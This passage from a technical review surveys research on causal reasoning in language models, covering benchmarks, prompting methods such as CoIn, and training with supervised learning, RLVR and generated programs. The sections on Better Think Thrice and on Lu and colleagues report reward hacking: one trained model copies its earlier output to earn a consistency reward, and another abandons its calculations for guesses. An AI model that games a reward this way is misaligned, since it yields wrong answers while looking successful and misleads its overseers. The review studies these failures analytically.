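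Of twelve models tested on 74 studies from 2025, GPT-5.1 scored highest (0.578), followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.544), and Kimi-K2 scored lowest (0.415). GPT-5.1 was fairly good at naming the outcome to measure (0.658) but matched the published statistical method only 49.3% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that models pick out the relevant parts of a policy but often fail to combine them into a workable design.

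The low scores on method choice are hard to interpret. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group it doesn't. A model that always gave that answer would match 57% of the studies, more than any of the twelve models did. But there are often several sound ways to study a policy, and a model that proposes a good alternative loses marks. A panel of economists judging each design on its merits would better show how many mismatches are mistakes.

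### Caution when the user wants a plan

A model might recognise that causal evidence is weak and still not say so when someone wants advice. Okumura (2026) tested this in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, using six scenarios about companies that adopt AI. In the academic version of each scenario, the model had to examine a finding "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical version, a manager wanted help with a decision or proposal. Four models each answered both versions of every scenario ten times, giving 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

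| Model | Cautious, academic (%) | Cautious, practical (%) | Cautious after a request to reconsider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura asked the models to reconsider each practical answer from a causal perspective. He takes the recovery as evidence that practical requests suppress a caution the models still have.

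The two versions differ in more than their purpose, though, because in five of the six scenarios the practical prompt leaves out the finding. The academic prompt about meetings reports that a department held fewer of them after it adopted AI agents, while the practical one says only that a company wants to adopt AI agents and asks where to start. Okumura describes the finding as shared background, but each answer came from a fresh session, so the model answering the practical prompt had not seen it. In these five scenarios the model had no correlation to be cautious about, and only 1 of its 200 practical answers counted as cautious.

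In the remaining scenario, both versions of the prompt include the evidence, a 40% fall in report-writing time at a consulting firm that adopted AI. Of the 40 practical answers, 34 were cautious, including all 30 from the Claude models and GPT-5.5. The figures missing from the other practical prompts may not explain the whole difference, because this prompt is also more open, with the manager asking how to judge the matter. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, which invites the caution that the scoring rewards. The study shows that models seldom volunteer causal warnings when a user asks for a plan and presents no evidence. Testing whether they drop a warning they would otherwise give would require two prompts that include the same figures and differ only in what the user wants.

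## Experiments with prompting and training

Okumura's models became far more cautious after one request to reconsider, so a prompt alone can bring out causal reasoning that a model would otherwise skip. Several groups have tried to do this systematically, using prompts that set out a procedure or checks that discard bad answers, while others have trained the models. With either approach, a higher score on the researchers' own questions is weak evidence of better causal reasoning, because models can also learn a test's surface patterns, as they did with CLadder. The evidence is stronger if the gain holds for a new causal graph, new wording or a new kind of question.

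### A procedure for counterfactual questions

CoIn (short for counterfactual inference) is the structured prompt that raised GPT-4o's score on CounterBench to 89.4%. Chen and colleagues designed it after classifying a sample of 50 errors that models made with the CausalCoT prompt. In 86% of these errors, the model had read the causal graph correctly but made a mistake in working out the consequences.

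One of their questions shows how CoIn divides the work. Vank causes Praf, Praf causes Scud, and Scud causes Wrenk. Wrenk and Scud together cause Yobb, which causes Glim. Glim and Scud together cause Spog, which causes Klep. Wrenk has occurred. Would Klep occur without Praf?

1. Extraction: the model lists the arrows, the stated facts and the rule for each event, such as "Wrenk AND Scud" for Yobb.
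2. Abduction: it works back from the observation. Wrenk occurred, so Scud, Praf and Vank must have occurred too.
3. Intervention: it sets Praf to 0, whatever Vank does.
4. Forward inference: it takes any event whose causes it already knows, applies the rule, and repeats this until it reaches Klep. Without Praf there is no Scud, and so no Wrenk, Yobb, Glim, Spog or Klep.
5. Validation: it recomputes every event from the rules and compares the results with what it wrote earlier.

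The middle three phases of the procedure are the abduction, action and prediction that we used for Ana. The prompt teaches the whole procedure through worked examples, though there is little validation in the printed ones. One demonstration just repeats its two steps, and the model's reply to the question about Nuv and Wrox ends without any check. Most of the gain probably comes from writing out the rules and applying them one at a time.

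| Model | Plain prompt (%) | CausalCoT (%) | CoIn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4 | 64.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

CoIn did not help GPT-3 and helped GPT-3.5 only a little. It helped models that could carry out each step but didn't do so unprompted. Models still misread the graph, and the share of errors caused by this rose from 12% to 50%. If these shares hold for GPT-4o, whose error rate fell from 24.2% to 10.6%, then errors from faulty inference fell from about 21% of all questions to 5%, while errors from misreading the graph rose from about 3% to 5%. With CoIn, GPT-4o answered every basic question correctly, but only 76.5% of those with a confounder.

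CoIn also helped on CLadder's counterfactual questions, where Gemini 1.5 models scored 79.0% with CoIn, 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with a plain prompt. Whether the story agreed with common sense made little difference. CoIn therefore helps with new stories and graphs, but the CLadder questions printed in Chen and colleagues' paper are the same kind as their own, with yes/no rules and no probabilities. They also did not test reasoning models, which already write out many of CoIn's steps and may have less to gain.

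### Undoing a change to check an answer

CoIn makes the prompt and the reply longer. *Better Think Thrice* describes double counterfactual consistency, a method that takes more computation but needs no answer key. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it, and answers the changed question. It then makes up a second change that undoes the first and answers again. The third answer should match the first.

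In one problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. Phi-4, a small open model, correctly answered that there were 14 balls. It then changed the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. To undo this change, it only had to restore the total to 62, but it also took away two stuffed animals and got 16. Because 16 does not match the original answer of 14, the method rejects the reply and has the model try again.

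The researchers argue that a model must be able to predict counterfactual outcomes to pass. However, the second answer plays no part in the comparison. If Phi-4 had said 500 balls for the changed question and then restored the total properly, it would have passed. The check mostly tests whether a model can make a change and undo it, which is some evidence that it understands interventions, but it doesn't test whether the model gets their consequences right. A model can also pass by copying, because it writes all three answers in one reply. (The researchers suggest using separate replies where this matters, at a higher cost.)

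Getting a reply that passed took 3.97 attempts on average. Each attempt contains three worked answers, so one accepted reply requires about twelve. The researchers compared this with asking the same model once, with or without two solved examples. A majority vote over twelve ordinary attempts would be a fairer comparison, because agreement between attempts raises accuracy on any kind of question. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong answers at random. Two independent attempts agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong one 4% of the time, so 90% of the agreed answers are right, without any causal reasoning.

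The researchers tried the method on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families, and the gains depended heavily on the kind of problem. On school arithmetic problems with an inserted condition or irrelevant information, accuracy rose substantially, except that the solved examples used to teach the three-step format made the Qwen models much worse at ignoring irrelevant information. With instructions alone, the Qwen models beat their ordinary scores on both kinds of problem. On programming problems with an altered string, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On unaltered school arithmetic, the method added little or nothing to what the solved examples achieved.

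*Better Think Thrice* also uses the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, which gave slightly larger gains on the altered arithmetic. But the models trained on the test questions, without the answers, so this result doesn't show whether the gains extend to new questions. Too much training also taught models to copy their earlier output. In one problem, Randolph, who is 55, will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, who is 50. Otherwise, his age counts as 0. After five passes of training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that 55 is at least 63 and answered 55. It later restated its own change instead of undoing it, and answered 55 again. That reply earns the full reward for consistency, although the correct answer is 0. The researchers had to stop training early to prevent this.

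### Training on factual and counterfactual pairs

Hüyük and colleagues compared three ways of using correct answers to train language models. Each method starts with one case and two questions about it, such as whether a tutored pupil passed and whether she would have passed without tutoring.

In the supervised version, a language model is given the correct yes or no for each question and writes a full answer, which the model in training learns to reproduce. In the second version, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely relative to the wrong ones. In the third, called causal consistency feedback, the model answers both questions in one dialogue, and training favours the higher-scoring pair of answers. A pair gets one point for each relationship it classifies correctly, out of the four on which the inconsistency rates are based: necessity,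 sufficiency and their two "absent" counterparts.

Suppose the pupil passed and needed the tutoring to pass. A pair with both answers right gets 4 points. If only the counterfactual is wrong, the model has misjudged necessity and the pair gets 3. If the model wrongly says that she failed, it misses a case of necessity and also puts her in a class where she doesn't belong, so the pair gets 2, whether or not the counterfactual is right. A correct counterfactual therefore earns no credit when the factual answer is wrong, whereas the other two methods would reward it by itself.

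The first test used a small model, Phi-3-mini, and a puzzle about four guests at a party. Training on only facts or only counterfactuals reduced errors on that kind of question but did not improve the sufficiency inconsistency rate, even with the same total number of examples. Training on both kinds helped, and causal consistency feedback greatly improved both error rates and consistency.

### From links to chains

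Hüyük and colleagues then tested the trained models on cause-and-effect relationships that were not in their training. For a chain A → B → C, they could train a model on the two links, A's effect on B and B's effect on C, and test it on A's effect on C. They could also train it on the whole chain and one link, and test it on the other link. In the puzzle, the gains carried over best from the two links to the whole chain.

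Their explanation is that training on both links includes changes to A and questions about C, though never together, while training only on the effects of A never includes a change to B. In the school lottery, tutoring raises homework by 0.5 and passing by 0.2. If tutoring works only through homework, the effect of homework on passing is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. But if half of the gain in passing comes from calmer nerves, the effect is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. When A also affected C directly in the puzzle, models trained on A's effects barely improved on questions about the effect of B.

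This explains what a learner could work out from the examples alone. But every question also states the rules for each guest, so a model that had learned to apply stated rules would not need to infer the missing link. The failure suggests that the model learned from training how particular pairs of guests go together more than how to use the rules.

Results were more mixed on three realistic problems, which concerned breast cancer treatment, faults on a power line and a school arithmetic question. The table shows the average inconsistency rate after training on both facts and counterfactuals, divided by the untrained model's rate. Values above 1 mean that training made the model less consistent.

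| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised | Separate preferences | Causal consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause and effect | The same pair | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One cause and effect | Same effect, another cause | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| One cause and effect | Same cause, another effect | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → C and A → B | B → C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
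| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Transfer from the chain to its second link worked about as well here as transfer from the links to the chain, but transfer from the chain to its first link was poor. Most of the table fits a simpler pattern, in which gains were large when the model had already trained on the effect in question and small or negative when the effect was new. Causal consistency feedback had no clear advantage over supervised training, and it did the most damage when the effect changed. Each row averages at most three problems, so small differences mean little. However, inconsistency rose by 80% when the question was about another effect of the same cause, so the model had not acquired a general skill.

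### Rewarding correct probabilities

Lu and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on how training interacts with model size. Each of their questions describes ten yes/no variables, v0 to v9, in a randomly generated graph, and states every arrow and conditional probability without a story. A question might ask for the distribution of v6 after someone sets v8 to 1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from one of Pearl's three levels. The 8,000 test questions per level came from different causal models with new graphs.

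With RLVR, the model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The supervised models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effects of training method and reasoning. The untrained models also wrote out their reasoning, so their scores help separate the two effects. The marking uses the same 0.01 margin as the reward.

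| Questions | Parameters (billions) | Untrained, with reasoning (%) | RLVR, with reasoning (%) | Supervised, answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 3 | 7.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 |
| | 7 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| | 32 | 58.7 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
| Intervention | 3 | 16.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| | 7 | 51.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| | 32 | 89.4 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| | 7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
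| | 32 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

RLVR outperformed supervised training on association and intervention at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but did worse at 3 billion. On counterfactuals, the supervised models scored slightly higher at every size, though the differences at the two larger sizes are within sampling error. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its supervised counterpart by 20 points on intervention and 11 on association by reasoning before it answered.

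(Association is harder than intervention here because the questions state the whole causal model. To answer an intervention question, a model fixes one variable and calculates forwards. To answer an association question, it often has to reason backwards from an effect to its likely causes.)

The averages don't show what the models learned, but Lu and colleagues also split the questions by how many of the ten variables are relevant to the answer. These are the percentages for intervention questions.

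| Training | Parameters (billions) | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 3 | 89.8 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Supervised | 3 | 97.7 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| RLVR | 7 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 58.6 |
| Supervised | 7 | 99.1 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| RLVR | 32 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 85.6 |
| Supervised | 32 | 99.7 | 45.9 | 22.1 |

When a question has one or two relevant variables, the answer is trivial or already appears in one of the probability tables. Such questions make up 52% of the total, so a model that only learned to find the right table entry would score about 52%. Both 3-billion-parameter models and the supervised 7-billion-parameter model scored close to that. RLVR taught the larger models to do the calculations that the other questions require.

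The supervised models do less badly under lenient marking because many of their answers are roughly right. Intervention accuracy also overstates how well a model distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. If nothing causes that variable, both give the same answer, as in one of the paper's examples.

### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement

To find out what reinforcement adds to reasoning, Lu and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model supervised training on its own written solutions. The untrained model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and they kept only those with correct answers. Training on these solutions gave 75.8% accuracy on intervention questions, compared with 58.2% for supervised training on answers alone and 90.4% for RLVR. Learning from written solutions thus accounts for a little over half of RLVR's advantage over answer-only training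 on intervention questions. It accounts for none of the advantage on association questions, where both kinds of supervised training scored 40.4%.

The gap remains partly because this second method draws on the untrained model's solutions, which are rarely correct on hard questions. In RLVR, the model keeps writing new solutions as it improves, so it can start learning from questions it could not solve at first. RLVR also used far more computation. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models each generated 1.92 million solutions (7,500 steps of 8 questions, with 32 solutions per question), whereas the second supervised method began with 256,000.

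OpenAI's o4-mini checked samples of the written solutions for errors in probability or causal reasoning, such as assuming that two related variables were independent or treating an intervention as an observation. After RLVR, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions with such errors fell from 40% to 16% on intervention questions and from 68% to 50% on association questions. These figures are rough, since one author's judgements matched o4-mini's on only 25 of 30 solutions. After RLVR, the models also more often summed out one or two variables at a time instead of writing one large sum, which leaves more room for error.

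RLVR had the opposite effect on the 3-billion-parameter model. The share of its solutions to intervention questions that made no attempt to sum over other variables rose from 36% to 80%. Instead, the model wrote a sentence or two about the question and then stated a number. Lu and colleagues suggest that its calculations failed so often that training steered it towards guessing. A lucky guess earns as much reward as a sound calculation. Training raised the model's score but removed most of the working on which its answers could have depended.

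### Transfer to other levels

The 32-billion-parameter model did almost as well when trained on a different kind of question from the one in the test. After RLVR on association questions, it scored 97.5% on intervention, as high as after training on intervention. Training on intervention gave 74.1% on association, compared with 78.0% for training on association. The 7-billion-parameter model generalized less well. It scored 87.5% on intervention after training on association, but only 39.7% on association after training on intervention, compared with 57.4% after training on association. At both sizes, supervised training on answers generalized less well than RLVR.

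Counterfactuals are the exception. A model can solve one exactly with a twin network, which has two copies of every variable, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with the same noise terms feeding both. For Ana, only one copy would contain the tutoring. Lu and colleagues read a sample of the solutions and found no attempt to do this, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt didn't help either. Reinforcement can only strengthen methods that a model already tries now and then, and these models apparently never tried building a twin network. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better on counterfactuals after RLVR on counterfactuals (16.4%) than after RLVR on interventions (16.6%).

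These scores cover only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual questions, because the researchers dropped those for which the observation and the intervention hardly changed the answer. On the full set, RLVR scored 73.3% and supervised training scored 59.2% at 32 billion parameters. The smaller set is the better test, because a model can answer many of the dropped questions correctly while ignoring the counterfactual.

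The counterfactual training did help with easier questions, a set of 790 CLadder counterfactuals without randomness that Lu and colleagues rewrote in their own formal notation. RLVR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on these from 67.5% to 84.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model already scored 99.0% without training, so it had little room to improve. Supervised training on answers lowered that model's score from 81.4% to 70.6%, so learning to state probabilities directly made it worse at simple causal logic.

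All the questions use one notation, so none of this tests new wording. Fine-tuned models did badly on reworded Corr2Cause questions, so these gains may not survive rewording.

### Training on programs

Xu and colleagues computed counterfactual answers by overriding a line of a program and rerunning it. The same method can generate training questions. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained models on such programs, using causal graphs from fixed templates. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) have a language model write the programs, so the graphs can vary and grow.

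GPT-5 builds each program one variable at a time, up to ten, and software checks after each addition that the program still runs. This works better than writing everything at once. Qwen2.5-7B successfully turned the rules of a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the program in one go. The training programs use meaningless four-letter names.

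The model has to predict every variable for each question, so it can't succeed by guessing a single yes or no. Each question is also a small test of consistency, because the values in an answer have to fit together. For counterfactuals, several settings of the background variables may fit what happened. Astorga and colleagues accept any outcome that follows from one of these settings, which avoids the problem of Ana's undetermined probability.

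They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which RLVR had improved so little. The model attempted questions about programs with two variables, and they trained it on its own correct solutions. They then repeated this with four, six and eight variables. The table gives accuracy on new programs with up to ten variables, some with meaningless names and others about medicine.

| Model | Meaningless names (%) | Medical content (%) |
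|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Training added 24 points on the familiar type of program and 13 on medical ones, so about half of the gain carried over to the new subject. The trained model outscored the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on both. On medical programs it still scored below Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger, later-generation model without this training. GPT-5.5's scores are surprisingly low for programs this short, given how well it did on CLadder's counterfactuals without randomness. They may reflect a limit on reasoning or the strict requirement to get every variable right, so the trained model's closeness to GPT-5.5 in the first column is not evidence of similar ability.

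With the same total of 64,800 questions, training on progressively larger programs worked better than training only on two-variable programs or only on eight-variable ones. Training also worked better when the model wrote new solutions at each program size than when it wrote them all at the start. Results kept improving as the number of questions of each type per program size rose from 5 to 135, with no sign of levelling off.

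This bears on whether small models have to reach a threshold before training can help. A 3-billion-parameter model can evidently improve at causal questions when the first ones are easy enough for it to solve. But the easier start may not fully explain the improvement. Lu and colleagues used a form of RLVR that skipped questions the model nearly always or almost never solved, and their smallest model rose only from 50.0% to 53.7% on intervention, still below supervised training. The programs also don't require summing probabilities, which may be the step that model couldn't do. If there is a threshold, it depends on the calculation involved as well as on model size.

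Astorga and colleagues tested new wording by translating programs into ordinary English. A model trained only on code with meaningless names improved on English descriptions of medical systems, and it did better than a model trained directly on English descriptions with meaningless names. Training on code first and then on those descriptions worked best. Scores also rose on causal problems from outside the project, including school arithmetic and three standard probability networks.

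A model can also learn from programs it writes itself, because running a program gives the right answer even if the model would get the question wrong. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from its own programs as from programs by GPT-5. Programs can also be made from existing knowledge, such as the stroke scale. Training on 8,000 questions generated from the scale gave better results than training on 400, especially for the larger programs, but the test questions came from the same scale, so they did not test the model on an unfamiliar causal system.
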